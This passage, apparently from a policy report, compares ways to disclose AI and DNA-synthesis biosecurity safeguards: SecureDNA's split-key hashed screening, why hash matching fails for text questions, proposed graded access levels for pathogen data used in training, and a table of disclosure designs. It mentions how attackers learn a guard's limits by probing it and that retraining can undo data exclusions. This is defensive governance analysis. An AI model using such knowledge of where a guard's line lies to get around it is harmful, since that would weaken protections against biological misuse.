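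Anyone who stole k could test guesses against the whole database, so SecureDNA splits k among several keyservers. With five keyservers, for example, any three could compute a hash together, but two could learn nothing about k. The servers change their shares of k regularly. They also limit how fast anyone can request hashes, so that a company can screen its orders but an attacker can't try billions of guesses.

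An AI developer could use the same kind of split to make a delayed release more credible. It could encrypt its list and divide the key among five institutions, so that any three could open the list when its release was due without any single institution being able to open it early.

Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on more than 150,000 pieces of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It would have denied about 0.4% of them. Every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched, and there were no random false alarms.

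A laboratory with permission to work on a hazard can get an exemption. Its biosafety officer approves a digital token that covers particular organisms, and the system then allows orders for them. The database also gives the DNA company a signed, dated receipt identifying the version used. An AI developer could attach a similar receipt to each refusal, so a reviewer could later look up the rule in force at the time.

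All the entries in the database were public hazards when Baum and colleagues wrote their paper, so their test didn't include any secret entries. A customer whose order matches a public hazard can see which one and dispute it. If the order matched a secret entry, the customer would learn only that the system had denied it. But denying an order that matches no public hazard would suggest that experts have found a new one. SecureDNA records each user's pattern of matches to help detect people who look for such denials.

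*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) found structural weaknesses in the protocol that could, in some circumstances, keep the system from detecting that someone had altered the database's answers.

### Why matching doesn't work for ideas

SecureDNA can look for exact matches because biologists can write a hazardous sequence in DNA's four-letter alphabet. Its designers can also work out many of the likely variants in advance and exclude any piece found in harmless genes.

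Nobody can use hashes to match ideas. "How do I make a sourdough starter?" and "Can bread rise if the shop has run out of yeast?" could have the same answer, but they share almost no words, and their hashes wouldn't match. A developer would have to predict every way of asking about a topic in every language. Even then, a matching phrase wouldn't show that a question was dangerous, since a doctor and an attacker can use the same term.

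A guard for text therefore has to interpret meaning, which hashing does not preserve. The developer's system needs the rules in a form it can apply, and users can learn about them by asking it questions.

Matching may become less reliable for DNA too. Baum and colleagues expect protein-design tools, like those in Microsoft's screening tests, to undermine it gradually.

### Graded controls on biological data

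A developer doesn't need to hide a boundary inside its model if the most hazardous data never reach the model. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from them. They note that more than 100 researchers endorsed controls of this general kind at a conference for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

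| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biology | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use and limits on downloads |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals spread and survive | Accredited users, with physical security keys |
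| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Approval for each use, in a secure computing environment |
| 4 | What could make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening in advance, with stricter identity checks |

Researchers would run their code on the data inside the secure environments and take out only results that had passed a check. Health researchers already work this way with patients' records, though not for training large AI models.

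The evidence for the proposal comes from models of DNA and protein. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 left out viral data when training them. Without it, ESM3 was noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses, and Evo 2 did poorly on human viruses. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, it became better at predicting others it hadn't seen. This suggests that the data matter, but it is also another case of further training partly undoing an exclusion.

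The evidence for the order of the levels is weaker. The higher levels rest on the assumption that a model needs both the sequences of viruses and experimental data about what the viruses do. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well a virus will reproduce from sequences alone. If larger models can also predict more dangerous properties this way, the levels would need revision.

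The controls would also apply only to new data. Viral sequences already in public databases would remain available, and they are enough to restore some of what developers removed from their models. Bloomfield and colleagues add that the system will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

They want clear rules because American policy has too often asked non-experts to apply vague ones, such as whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated". Their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 use the same phrase. They propose that an independent board turn the definitions into objective rules by naming the virus families, types of data and quantities that belong at each level. Those rules would be much easier for scientists to follow, but they would also show attackers more precisely which data are valuable. The published definitions give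 attackers less guidance because their categories resemble those that officials have used in public for decades.

Scientists would have stronger rights under this proposal than under any of the trusted-access schemes. They would get a decision by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. Restrictions would lift for a pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak, when sharing data quickly does the most good.

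### How the designs compare

| Design | What the public learns | What an attacker learns | What a scientist can contest | Where people have used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | Which fields the developer restricts | Very little | The breadth of a category | Anthropic, for Fable 5 |
| Safe list | Which work the model will help with | Forbidden topics, if the list is nearly complete | Any refusal of listed work | OpenAI, for vetted organisations |
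| Harmless examples | How the developer applies its rules | Roughly where the line is, if the examples crowd around it | Refusals of similar questions | Marshall and colleagues, on request |
| Trusted access | Who can apply | More answers, for an attacker who passes the checks | Little, if the company has sole discretion | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Error rates with independent tests | How often the guard is wrong | Weak spots, if the developer breaks down missed hazards by field | Unfair treatment of a field | Partly, in outside tests of refusals |
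| Delayed release | Old entries | Any entry that is still useful | Past decisions | Software flaws |
| Salted hash | That a list exists and when it changed | Nothing about its contents | Secret changes to the rules | Unpublished security reports |
| Private matching | How the system works | Yes-or-no answers at a limited rate | Denials, with an exemption or a visible match | SecureDNA |
| Graded data controls | Which kinds of data are sensitive, in order | Which kinds of data are most valuable | Classifications, through an appeal | Proposal only |

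None of these designs lets the public argue about a particular secret entry while it is in force. A confidential reviewer may correct a mistaken entry, but the scientists it affects have to trust the reviewer.

The designs also can't stop people from learning about a guard by using it. Someone still has to judge how much the published part would help an attacker, with hardly any evidence. The designs don't bind developers who choose not to take part, and an attacker can use those developers' models instead.
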